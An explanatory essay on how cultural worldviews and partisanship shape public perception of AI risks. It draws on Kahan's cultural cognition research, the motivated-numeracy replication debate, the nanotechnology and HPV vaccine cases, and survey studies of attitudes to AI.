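# How political worldviews shape which AI risks people take seriously

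## How values and party can shape which risks people fear

Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how serious a danger is. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s and have found that people on opposite sides of politics often disagree about the facts of a danger as well as the remedy. Familiar examples in the United States are climate change, nuclear waste and private gun ownership. Artificial intelligence (AI) could become another, because it raises several dangers and people with different politics may fear different ones.

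Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend. Pollsters seldom use the word and usually ask about the result people fear, humans losing control. Job displacement means AI replacing human workers, whether employers dismiss staff or stop hiring. Concentration of power means AI giving a few companies, officials or governments far more control over everyone else.

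### The cultural theory of risk

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the influential argument that communities choose which dangers to take seriously. In their view, calling conduct dangerous invites blame and restriction, so people readily believe in dangers that discredit conduct they dislike and resist believing in dangers that discredit their own way of life. *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (Lord, 2018), a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, recounts their example of the Hima of Uganda, who believed that contact with women made cattle sick. Douglas thought this belief helped reserve cattle-herding for men. Douglas and Wildavsky explained disputes over pollution in the same way. People who already see big business as a source of injustice find it easy to believe that factories poison the air, while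 people who admire enterprise or trust those in charge find it hard.

Douglas described ways of life along two dimensions. "Grid" is the extent to which rank, sex, age or office determines what a person may do. "Group" is the extent to which people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. A person's worldview is their settled preference for how society should be ordered on both dimensions.

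Karl Dake, a doctoral student of Wildavsky's, made an early attempt to measure worldviews by building a separate scale for each one from surveys of San Francisco and Oakland. Later users found that the same respondent could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, and the theory makes no prediction for such a person. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, describes how he and his collaborators fixed this by using two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "we have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" on the first scale and "the government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" on the second. Other items lean the opposite way, so that nobody reaches an extreme score by agreeing with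 everything. The two totals place each respondent at a single point on a map with four corners. Americans answer the items fairly consistently. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items move together and has a maximum of 1, is 0.84 for the six-item hierarchy scale and 0.76 for the individualism scale.

People in each corner can be expected to fear different risks. The middle column below combines Kahan's descriptions with older descriptions that Lord summarises. Neither was writing about AI, so the right-hand column extends their reasoning to it.

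| Corner | Expected pattern of fear | What would follow for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarian | Stresses climate change, air pollution, nuclear waste and guns; sees industry as a source of unfair inequality | Alarm wherever a company is to blame, above all over lost jobs and corporate power |
| Hierarchical individualist | Doubts environmental and gun risks; resents outside interference; worries about social deviance | Doubt about warnings that indict industry; worry about officials using AI to control people |
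| Hierarchical communitarian | Stresses threats to social order such as crime, civil unrest and moral decline | Worry about machines that answer to no authority, and about job losses that unsettle families and towns |
| Egalitarian individualist | Stresses war and heavy regulation, which disrupt free dealings between people | Worry about surveillance and monopoly; little alarm about AI that people choose to use |

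The second row departs from the original theory. Douglas and many of her followers assigned it to "fatalists", who attribute misfortune to bad luck and have no typical set of fears. Kahan could not see how fatalism could be a group's way of life, so he replaced the fatalist with the cowboy, who resents government but runs his own ranch as a strict hierarchy.

Misalignment fits the table worst because a machine that escapes human control doesn't discredit any particular way of life until someone assigns blame, perhaps to reckless companies or to officials who failed to act. Kahan accepts that the cultural meanings of risks depend on a society's history. He thinks the theory is useful if it predicts that people with opposing worldviews will form opposing camps, even if it can't predict which issues will divide them. That defence is reasonable, but it means an analyst who already has the poll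 results can find a cultural meaning for almost any pattern in them.

Studies differ on how much worldviews explain. Kahan and his collaborators surveyed 1,800 Americans to examine why white men rate environmental dangers lower than women and minorities do. The difference came entirely from white men with hierarchical views, and it was largest among those who were also individualists. Kahan reasons that these men have the most to lose if people accept that industry harms the environment, because their standing comes from positions of authority in industry and government. Lord cites weaker results from a meta-analysis by Xue and colleagues of seventeen studies that used Dake's scales or variants of them. The average correlation with fear of environmental risks was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the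 variation between people. Lord also wrote new scales for Britain and gave them to a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people. These scales hardly predicted environmental fears, though they predicted fears about threats to social order better, so the American findings may not hold elsewhere.

Worldview and party overlap only partly. Hierarchical individualists lean Republican and egalitarian communitarians lean Democratic, but Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) note in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that people with strong worldviews are not highly partisan. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, describes party and ideology on its website as "relatively blunt" measures of the loyalties that matter. A poll that records only party can therefore miss divisions within a party.

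### Four explanations for a political split

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms to explain why people's worldviews correlate with the risks they fear. More than one may operate in the same person.

Kahan's explanation is cultural cognition, the thesis that people judge risks and evidence in ways that fit their group's worldview. It is a form of motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. Here the motive is to keep one's standing among friends, neighbours and colleagues. It starts when a position on a factual question becomes a sign of group membership. A member who then meets new evidence has an interest in both being right and belonging. Being right about climate change brings an individual almost no benefit, since one person's opinion does not alter the climate, but disagreeing with the group can lose them trust, friendships and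 even work. So the member unknowingly reads the evidence in the group's favour. Kahan and colleagues stress that the conditions for this are rare. Americans do not divide politically over antibiotics or radiation from mobile phones, because views on these do not signal group membership.

If this account is right, the public should show no political split over misalignment until belief in the risk becomes a sign of group membership. After that, people should split even when they read the same reports. Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology, which most participants had barely heard of, suggested that balanced information can be enough to cause such a split.

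People can also form a view of a risk from an elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what people like them think, without weighing any evidence about the danger. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, gave randomly chosen American adults party cues on five policy issues and asked for their opinions immediately and again three days later. About half of the effect remained after three days, so the cues had done more than prompt a passing answer. In the two large experiments of *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, participants relied less on party cues when they received information about a policy, but effortful thinking alone did not have this effect. Few voters know what an AI bill contains, so party cues are likely to have a strong effect on their views of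 AI, whichever position the leader takes. If a president who has mocked the dangers of AI starts to warn of them, followers are likely to become more concerned, even though their worldviews have not changed.

Solution aversion is the tendency to play down a danger because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Warnings usually come with a proposal, and people who dislike it may play down the danger to avoid concluding that something of the kind is necessary. In an experiment Kahan reports, two groups read a newspaper article about a scientific panel that had found global warming to be real, man-made and potentially catastrophic. The panel called for stricter pollution rules in one version and more nuclear power in the other. The proposal has no bearing on whether the earth is warming, yet individualists and hierarchists were significantly more likely to accept the findings when the panel recommended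 nuclear power. Kahan attributes the result to identity, arguing that nuclear power affirms what these readers value, so the bad news threatens them less. The experiment cannot separate his explanation from plain dislike of regulation.

The remedy most often proposed for AI risks is government regulation. If solution aversion affects how people judge those risks, people who dislike regulation should rate the danger of losing control of AI lower when a question mentions a new federal agency than when it mentions a remedy they accept, such as private lawsuits. If conservatives instead feared AI as much as liberals and rejected only the agency, that would count against solution aversion, because they would be opposing a remedy without denying the problem.

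People who reason without bias can also come to disagree about a risk because they trust different sources. Suppose two people each put the chance that advanced AI will escape human control at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and then read a warning from an AI company's own safety staff. How much each revises that estimate depends on the warning's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not. One reader thinks the staff would seldom raise a false alarm and assigns a ratio of 4. The other suspects the company of advertising its product's power, thinks the warning would be almost as likely either way, and assigns 1.2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio. The trusting reader's odds become 1/4 × 4 = 1, or 50%, and the suspicious reader's become 1/4 × 1.2 =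 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. Their estimates now differ by 27 points. A second, independent warning with the same ratios would take them to 80% and about 26%.

Some evidence suggests that partisan trust is sincere. In the experiments of *Sincere or motivated partisan bias in advice-taking*, participants favoured advice from their own party. Raising the stakes did not reduce this bias, though it should have if participants were merely indulging a preference. Democrats sincerely but wrongly believed that fellow Democrats were better at the task, while Republicans made this kind of mistake much less. When feedback suggested that members of the other party were competent, participants revised their opinion of them substantially.

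Trust and motive are hard to separate, though. Kahan's group told participants about an author who had a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only whether the author called climate change, nuclear power or concealed handguns a high or a low risk. Participants were far more willing to call the author a trustworthy expert when the author's conclusion suited their worldview. Kahan counts this as bias, but someone who already has good reason to think nuclear waste is safe may reasonably think less of a professor who says otherwise, and belief and trust then reinforce each other.

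A party gap in a single poll is consistent with all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary one factor and keep the others constant.

| Explanation | Change only this | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of group identity | Whether a finding about AI honours or embarrasses the reader's group | The reader judges the same evidence differently |
| Elite cues | The position of the reader's party leader | Opinion follows the leader in either direction, with no new evidence |
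| Solution aversion | The remedy that accompanies the warning | Belief in the danger rises when the remedy suits the reader |
| Ordinary learning | What the reader knows of the source's past accuracy | Trust, and then belief, move towards the record in both parties |

Where experiments are impractical, comparing countries can help separate the effects of party conflict from those of worldview. Pennycook et al. (2021), in *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, treated the pandemic as a natural experiment, since culturally similar countries faced the same disease without the extreme politicization of the United States. Researchers could make a similar comparison for AI by checking whether hierarchical individualists doubt its dangers only in countries where parties have fought over them. If so, party conflict explains their doubt better than worldview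 does.

### The numeracy experiment and its critics

Much of the case for identity protection has rested on an experiment that Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic ran in 2013 with 1,111 American adults. It tested two explanations for political disputes over facts. If the disputes come from a poor grasp of science, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. If they come from protecting identity, those people may disagree more, because they are better equipped to defend their side's position.

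Participants took a numeracy test, then read a small table of results from an invented study and said what the results showed. Some read about a cream for skin rashes, and others read about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so the same numbers showed the cream or ban working in one version of the table and backfiring in the other.

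*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of policy data that is easy to misread. In the example, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Many people compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75%) than of those without it (84%).

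In the 2013 experiment, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. Numeracy helped both liberals and conservatives on the skin cream problem, but on the handgun ban problem it helped mainly when the right answer was one that the participant's own side would welcome. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when the data contradicted it. The difference was 25 points among less numerate partisans. Kahan and colleagues infer that people accept a first impression they like and check the arithmetic when they don't like it, and that only the numerate can then find the answer they were hoping for. They call this rational for the individual but harmful for a democracy. Their most striking claim rests on the extra 20 points of polarization among the numerate, but that estimate has a margin of error of plus or minus 16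 points, so the true effect could be quite small.

Other teams have struggled to reproduce this effect. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but no greater bias among more numerate people. In a letter reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Kahan complains that the new study had a different sample size and a different spread of numeracy and ideology, and that calling it a failed replication was misleading. He had a point, since a small or uniform sample can easily miss an effect that depends on the combination of two traits.

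Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to meet that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They registered their plan in advance, consulted one of the original researchers about the sample, and recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel. They kept the original numbers and added four other divisive topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the original topic, politics swayed the less numerate half by 19 points and the more numerate half by 2, the reverse of the original finding, but this difference was not statistically significant.

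Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier replication attempts by independent teams, finding one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. They list *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, a modified replication by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, among the failures. On climate change, *Motivated reasoning about climate change* similarly reports clear motivated reasoning but inconclusive evidence on the role of numeracy. The smaller claim that politics biases how people read evidence has held up, but the idea that able reasoners are the most partisan now looks doubtful. It is therefore a weak basis for assuming that a public better informed about AI would be more divided.

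That tilt may not come from a motive. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) object to the two designs used in most of this research. In one, researchers describe the same study as reaching a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Such an experiment identifies a motive only if the random assignment changes nothing else that affects the answer, but in both designs it does change something else. For a conservative, the news that a handgun ban reduced crime is unwelcome, but it also conflicts with what she already believed, and a careful person examines a surprising result more closely whatever she hopes to find. Similarly, attributing a statement to the other party changes how credible it seems as well as how pleasant it is. The two readers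 in the worked example above would look biased in such an experiment, even though neither is.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to remove this confusion by measuring what participants believed about each topic beforehand. People did about 6 points better when the right answer matched their prior beliefs. After accounting for these beliefs, the effect of political identity shrank only a little, to about 8 points. This is consistent with a real but modest motive, although survey questions measure prior beliefs roughly, and part of the remaining effect may come from beliefs the questions missed.

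### Do worldviews cause fears?

All these experiments randomly assign information but not worldviews, so they cannot establish that a worldview produces a fear. Fear of disorder could instead make people favour hierarchy, or upbringing could produce both the worldview and the fear. Lord's thesis points out that nobody had tested the causal claim directly, and its second half describes an attempt to do so.

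Lord tried to shift people's worldviews to see whether their fears would change too. The method came from terror management theory, according to which people who think about their own death become more attached to their cultural values. An earlier study had reported that participants became more egalitarian when they received an egalitarian message just before a reminder of death. After a pilot, Lord ran the full experiment with 594 people. One group received the egalitarian message and the reminder, and everyone completed the British worldview scales and rated a range of risks. The two groups did not differ in their ratings of risk, but they did not differ in hierarchy or individualism either. Because the treatment had not shifted worldviews, the result counts neither for nor against the claim that worldviews influence which risks people fear.

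The message may have been too weak, or worldviews may be as stable as Kahan supposes. If they are that stable, no ten-minute exercise will shift them and the claim will stay hard to test. The anthropologist Steve Rayner, by contrast, thought that outlooks belong to institutions and that people change theirs as they move from one to another. Kahan doubts this, but has suggested testing it by moving people at random between places such as nuclear plants, universities and trading floors to see whether their fears change. When he wrote, he knew of nobody who had tried this.

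## Two earlier cases: nanotechnology and the HPV vaccine

Researchers may be unable to change people's worldviews, but they can choose a risk that people have no opinion about and watch opinions form. In the mid-2000s they could do this with nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. Vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B allow a different kind of test, because the two do similar things but only the HPV vaccine caused a political fight in the United States.

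### The nanotechnology experiment

Early polls found that few Americans had heard of nanotechnology and that most of those who knew about it liked it. Some researchers inferred that everyone else would like it too once they learned more. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this idea against the theory of cultural cognition, which predicts that people will divide by worldview as they learn more. *Nature Nanotechnology* published a version of the study in 2009.

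In December 2006 the team surveyed about 1,850 American adults online. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. Of this group, 53% had heard nothing at all about nanotechnology and 28% had heard "just a little". The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and a paragraph on risks, in random order. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, and new ways to treat disease and clean up the environment. According to the paragraph on risks, research was inconclusive, but some nanomaterials might harm people who breathed them in, and invisible monitoring devices could threaten privacy. Everyone then said whether the risks would slightly or greatly outweigh the benefits, or the reverse.

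Kahan later summarised the result in percentages. Without the two paragraphs, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians gave the same response, with 61% of each group expecting the benefits to outweigh the risks. With the paragraphs, the figures were 86% for hierarchical individualists and 23% for egalitarian communitarians. These percentages come from a statistical model, but the groups' actual average answers were much closer together. The table gives these averages on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers mean more confidence in the benefits and 2.5 is the midpoint.

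| Corner | Definition only | With both paragraphs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |

If only 23% of a group put the benefits first, the group's average could be at most 2.46, with all of that 23% answering 4 and everyone else answering 2. The egalitarian communitarians averaged 2.57, so the modelled percentages probably describe people with much stronger worldviews than the typical member of each group.

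The averages also show that the split ran mainly between individualists and communitarians. Worry rose as much among hierarchical communitarians as among egalitarian communitarians, and hierarchical communitarians ended up the most worried of the four groups. The gap between hierarchists and egalitarians also widened, but this change was significant only at the 10% level, on a one-tailed test that counts only differences in the predicted direction. Republicans and Democrats had identical averages without the information and differed by 0.12 with it, which was not statistically significant. All these estimates are rough because the 350 informed participants average fewer than 90 per group.

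The sample as a whole hardly moved, from 2.66 to 2.65, so information did not produce the general enthusiasm that some researchers had expected. Kahan and colleagues also worked out why the early polls had been misleading. People who already knew about nanotechnology were less worried than others about nuclear power, private guns and mad cow disease, and their knowledge of nanotechnology is unlikely to explain their views on these unrelated risks. They were disproportionately male, well educated and individualist. The first people to take an interest in a technology can therefore be a poor guide to how everyone else will react.

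### Why the predicted split never came

Kahan's group then tested whether the choice of example mattered. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that when the researchers emphasized consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit and egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. Emphasizing the use of nanotechnology to monitor pollution had the opposite effect. The team had hoped that everyone would like the idea of companies profiting from cleaning up the environment, but it did not bring the groups together. Mentioning dangers that nanotechnology could reduce, such as arsenic in groundwater or attacks with biological weapons, made people more afraid of nanotechnology itself.

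Kahan and David Rejeski, of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in Washington, concluded that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. John Gastil, one of Kahan's co-authors, had predicted more cautiously in a statement from the project that attitudes might divide as nanotechnology gained a higher profile.

Nanotechnology did not become a partisan issue. The share of Americans who had "heard a lot" about it was 10% in 2006, then 6%, and about five years later 5%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle*. Priest observed in *No Objections to Nano?* that it aroused much less public concern than biotechnology. Low attention doesn't rule out a small party gap, but the parties never took opposing sides.

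This outcome shows that a split in a survey can lead to little, but it does not refute the experiment, because Gastil's forecast depended on publicity that never came. Participants read two paragraphs once and answered immediately, so nobody knows whether their differences lasted until the next day. Kahan and Rejeski themselves described the laboratory conditions as remote from real nanotechnology research.

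### How two similar vaccines reached the public

HPV is the most common sexually transmitted infection in the United States and the main cause of cervical cancer, which kills about 3,000 American women a year (Kahan and Landrum 2017, *A Tale of Two Vaccines*). In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration approved Gardasil, an HPV vaccine made by the drug company Merck. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) soon recommended it for all girls aged 11 or 12, before most become sexually active. Dozens of states considered requiring it for school enrolment, and the proposals failed in all but one. *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (Kahan 2013) reports that only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the course of injections.

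Like HPV, hepatitis B is sexually transmitted and causes cancer, in this case of the liver. In the 1990s, the CDC recommended vaccinating all children against it, and states steadily added the vaccine to their school requirements without political controversy. The Cultural Cognition Project points out that hepatitis B vaccination rates stayed above 90% while legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine.

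Kahan attributes the difference largely to Merck's commercial strategy. The company wanted to establish Gardasil before GlaxoSmithKline could sell a rival vaccine, Cervarix, so it asked for fast-track review, which the Food and Drug Administration reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Merck qualified on the basis of cervical cancer, so the approval covered only girls and women. Kahan thinks that ordinary review would have led to approval for both sexes about three years later. Instead, the public heard that only schoolgirls would receive a vaccine against a sexually transmitted disease, and *The Village Voice* headlined an article on it "The Slut Shot".

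Merck also paid for a nationwide campaign to persuade legislatures to make the vaccine compulsory. Kahan and Landrum describe how the company provoked religious conservatives by hiring Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, whom many religious conservatives admired. Perry ordered that girls have the vaccine before enrolling in school. Journalists then uncovered the contributions and, soon afterwards, Merck's payments to Women in Government. The Texas legislature repealed the order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its campaign. Virginia, the only state to pass such a law, did so after Merck agreed to open a Gardasil factory there.

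The hepatitis B vaccine needed no such campaign, because legislatures had already left the list of required vaccines to health officials. In Connecticut, for example, the law requires the health commissioner to follow schedules published by a CDC committee and two medical associations. Officials can add a vaccine to such a list without a vote, so campaigners have little to fight over. Most parents then hear about the vaccine from a paediatrician they chose. Kahan and Landrum believe that many parents instead learned of the HPV vaccine from news about a political conflict, and then judged their paediatrician by whether he or she agreed with their side.

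The comparison is also relevant to solution aversion. States made hepatitis B vaccination compulsory too, so dislike of compulsion cannot by itself explain why only the HPV vaccine divided people. But compulsion did matter, since groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose approval of the HPV vaccine if legislatures did not mandate it. Perhaps an unwelcome remedy affects how people view a danger only when a public campaign draws their attention to the remedy.

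### The HPV experiment

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment with 1,538 American adults, run in 2007 while the dispute was under way. One group rated the vaccine's risks and benefits without reading any arguments. A second group read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against. A third read the same arguments beside photographs of fictional professors, whose book titles hinted at their values. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood* and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

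The researchers combined the answers into a four-point scale on which higher numbers mean more fear of the vaccine. Among people given no arguments, they estimated that hierarchical individualists were 0.16 points more fearful than egalitarian communitarians. The gap was 0.57 among people given arguments from unnamed experts, and 0.83 when each argument came from the kind of professor most likely to make it. When the professors swapped sides, so that the one who shared a reader's values argued against the position the reader was inclined to hold, the gap fell to 0.16 and was not statistically significant. The nanotechnology researchers found a similar convergence when people saw experts with values like their own on both sides of the debate.

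This looks like good evidence that the choice of messenger can prevent a split, but the averages are less encouraging for anyone promoting a vaccine. Reading the arguments raised the overall fear score from 2.31 to 2.81, more than the 0.41-point increase in the gap. Swapping the professors' sides brought the two groups closer together, at an estimated 2.93 for hierarchical individualists and 2.77 for egalitarian communitarians, but both scores were well above those of similar people who had read nothing (2.38 and 2.22).

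Two other results call for caution. Neither worldview scale alone had a statistically significant effect on how people reacted to the unattributed arguments, although the two did in combination. Among participants who saw the professors, worldview and closeness to the professors' values together explained only 7% of the variation in fear.

The study also did not test a plain recommendation with no sign of disagreement, which would have resembled the introduction of the hepatitis B vaccine. The researchers told every participant at the start that some public health experts favoured vaccinating all girls and others opposed it. Kahan's view that quiet advice from paediatricians would have prevented conflict over the HPV vaccine is therefore plausible but untested.

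The historical comparison has a similar weakness. The vaccines differed in several ways at once, so comparing two cases cannot show which difference mattered most. The HPV vaccine was new, initially for girls only, and meant for children approaching puberty. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so a parent could accept that vaccine without thinking about a child's future sex life. Kahan and Landrum acknowledge that many things probably contributed to the HPV dispute, and note that Rhode Island required the vaccine through its ordinary administrative process in 2015. This shows that the quieter route was available, but one state's decision nine years later is weak evidence of what would have happened nationally in 2006.

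### What carries over to AI

The nanotechnology experiment suggests that information alone can divide people, even when they start with no opinion. The vaccine cases suggest that how an issue enters politics can matter more than its content. These findings are hard to reconcile, because if two balanced paragraphs were enough to start a lasting dispute, the hepatitis B vaccine should have caused one too. Most likely, worldviews make people ready to disagree, and a visible fight between groups they recognise turns this readiness into a settled division. If so, no AI risk is bound to become partisan, but who sponsors the first bills and which body decides on them could have lasting effects.

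Unlike nanotechnology, AI is something people use every day. Four in five participants in the 2006 survey knew almost nothing about nanotechnology, so a short text could easily shape their answers. People who use AI at work have their own evidence about what it does well and whose tasks it might replace, so a politician's opinion may sway them less. But they learn much less from daily use about whether a future system could escape human control, so they still have to trust somebody else on that question, as parents do with vaccines.

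AI also has many applications, so which groups worry may depend on which application is in the news. The experiment with consumer goods and pollution monitoring suggests that individualists could be relaxed about AI in a shop but alarmed about AI in a tax office, and egalitarians the reverse. The same survey question about "the risks of AI" would then divide people differently from one month to the next.

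Because so much money is invested in AI, it is unlikely to be as uncontroversial as nanotechnology was. AI companies have the same kind of reason to influence legislation that Merck had, and many of them and their opponents can afford campaigns. A sponsor with an obvious commercial interest can discredit even a sensible proposal, as Merck did in Texas.

The hepatitis B vaccine's route would be harder to follow for AI. That route relied on officials with established powers, a schedule that medical bodies agreed on, and doctors whom parents already trusted. The process could also move slowly, whereas an AI system may be obsolete before a three-year review is complete. Experts disagree in public about the risk of losing control of AI, and no profession advises families on AI as paediatricians do on vaccines. State legislatures are also already voting on AI bills. Leaving the rules to officials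 and company specialists might avoid a partisan fight, but it could also alarm people who already fear that AI will put too much power in too few hands.

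## Surveys that measure worldview and attitudes to AI together

The nanotechnology and vaccine experiments measured each person's worldview as well as their view of the risk. Few AI surveys do this. Most record party or ideology, which overlap only partly with worldview. The most thorough exception dates from spring 2021, eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, when most people had little experience of AI.

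### Values and support for AI in 2021

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, race and region. They also surveyed 425 master's students finishing an online AI course at Georgia Tech. The researchers treat these students as experts. Most of the students worked in computing, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI.

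Participants answered questions about four values before the survey mentioned AI. The statements on individualism and egalitarianism came from Kahan's scales. Others measured risk aversion (a general reluctance to take chances) and techno-skepticism (unease about new technology combined with distrust of the people who develop it). Participants then said whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation. They answered first about AI in general and then about six applications: predictive policing, automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised recommendations and autonomous weapons. For each application, they first read a short text that gave a benefit and a concern.

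The researchers analysed the answers with structural equation modelling. This method estimates each value from what a person's answers to several related statements have in common, so one odd answer matters less. At the same time, it estimates a chain of relationships, which here ran from values and demographic traits to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support for using, managing and regulating AI. An individualist might support AI because she expects to gain from it (an indirect effect) or for some other reason (a direct effect). To test whether a link matters, researchers remove it and check how much worse the model fits the data.

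O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed the direction of each link, reasoning that AI was too minor a topic in public debate to change anyone's basic values. That was plausible in 2021 but is less so now. They acknowledge that a model with different links could fit the same answers equally well.

Individualists tended to support AI, as they do most technologies, and techno-skeptics tended not to. Egalitarians and risk-averse people also leaned towards support, although both groups usually distrust new technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken hierarchies they dislike.

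Another possible explanation is the shortened scales. A short version of Kahan's scales that kept their mix of opposing statements proved unreliable in pilot surveys, so the researchers used only four statements for each value, with agreement always indicating that value. Someone who tends to agree with any survey statement would then look both individualist and egalitarian, and might well express support for AI too. There is some sign of this, since individualism and egalitarianism were clearly opposed among the students but much less so among the public until the researchers removed inattentive respondents. But removing them changed the main results little, so careless answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

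The analysis also treats each value separately, whereas Kahan's theory concerns combinations of the two scales. It could therefore have missed an effect that appears only in combination, as in the HPV experiment.

### Why expected benefit did not predict support for regulation

People who expected AI to bring benefits were much more likely to support its use, which is unsurprising because the two questions are so similar. Expected benefit had little to do with views on governance. The full model accounted for 20.1% of the variation in support for government regulation and 23.5% of the variation in support for careful management. These figures fell only to 19.0% and 22.0% when the links from expected benefit to support were removed, but to 8.4% and 9.0% when the links from the four values were removed.

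The second comparison is weaker evidence for worldviews than it looks, because it removes all four values at once, including techno-skepticism. One of the techno-skepticism statements was "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable", and anyone who agrees with that can be expected to want AI managed. The comparison doesn't show how much individualism and egalitarianism contribute without techno-skepticism.

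People who expect to benefit from AI can disagree about regulating it. Some may want rules that keep a useful technology trustworthy, while others fear that rules will slow it down, and these views cancel out in an average. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that city dwellers and people with high incomes expected more personal benefit from AI and were more likely to want regulation. Conservatives expected less benefit and were less willing to let the government regulate AI. The researchers conclude that opinions on governing AI mostly reflect broader attitudes to regulation.

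Solution aversion does not easily explain why conservatives were warier of AI, because people who play down a problem to avoid regulation should not be warier than everyone else. This evidence is only indirect, since the survey asked about benefit and support, not how likely any danger was. Conservatives were also not wary of every use, and supported AI for predictive policing and autonomous weapons more than others did.

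The students' answers allow a rough check on motivated reasoning among people with a career interest in AI. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did, and self-driving cars 1.29 points higher. But they rated recommendation systems, a large and profitable business, 0.16 points lower. They were also younger, richer, less individualist and less techno-skeptical than the public, so career interest may not explain their enthusiasm. Their support for government regulation was almost the same as the public's.

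### Related measures since 2021

Later researchers have mostly measured things that resemble worldview. Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *'AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!'*, studied 1,027 Germans and found, as they had expected, that authoritarianism had an ambivalent relationship with attitudes to technology. Authoritarianism is similar in some ways to a preference for hierarchy, but the two are measured on different scales. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that views on regulation were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated AI's riskiness and predictability, the need to regulate it, and whether their country should give up some sovereignty to cooperate with others. Willingness to give up sovereignty is a political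 value, but a much narrower one than a worldview.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, measured what 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India value in their jobs. About a quarter of workers (26%) cared mainly about pay and benefits. They were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most supportive of redistribution. But among people who expected AI to damage work in their own industry, political pessimism rose most steeply in those who valued their job for its purpose, company or status. People can therefore react differently to the same threat depending on what they stand to lose. These are values about work, though, and someone who loves their job may hold any view of how society should be organised.

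### Four types of worry in the Pew data

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) makes a more direct claim about worldviews, based on answers that 5,255 American adults gave to the Pew Research Center in August 2024. Six questions asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and job loss. Three more asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation would go far enough. The researchers used latent class analysis, which groups respondents by their pattern of answers, and settled on four groups.

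| Type | Share of adults | Usual answer on the six concerns | Distrust AI with important decisions | Say regulation does not go far enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 79% | 67% |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 68% | 65% |
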